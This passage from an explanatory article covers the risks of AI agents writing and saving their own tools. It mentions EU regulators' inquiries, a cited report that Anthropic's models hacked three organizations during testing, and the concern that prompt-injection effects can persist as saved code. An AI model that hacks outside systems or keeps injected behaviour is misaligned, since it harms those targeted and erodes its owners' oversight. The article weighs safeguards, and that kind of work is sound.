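They have also drawn the European Commission's attention. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January. So far the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Any ruling would concern how developers contain their models in tests, and may not settle what an owner must do when a released agent writes itself a new tool.

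### When tool-making is worth the risk

The best safety argument for letting agents build tools is that people can inspect a saved tool. A person can read the 44 functions in Amazon's warehouse library, but nobody will read new code written for each alarm. When a result looks wrong, the owner can also rerun the same version on the same inputs to see what happened.

Once the agent's library contains the functions it needs, the owner can take away `run_python`. The list of approved tools then once again limits what the agent can do, provided that none of the saved tools runs code or commands supplied as input. If the agent later needs something new, the owner could turn code-writing back on in a separate sandbox and review the result before adding it to the library.

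The argument for strict limits is that a tool library also preserves whatever goes wrong. Lin and colleagues note that restarting an ordinary agent clears the effects of a successful prompt injection, but an agent that writes tools may have saved those effects as code. They describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool stays in the library for good because it is useful. The tool need not stay if the system's owner can withdraw it, but someone has to notice the danger first. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, says in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the task is increasingly to govern what authority agents have and which actions need approval.

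When an agent repeats one procedure thousands of times, reviewing each saved tool properly is worth the owner's time. *Is Bash All You Need?* found no detectable gain from self-written tools on varied office tasks, so for that kind of work, throwaway code in a tightly restricted sandbox gives about the same results without a library to maintain.
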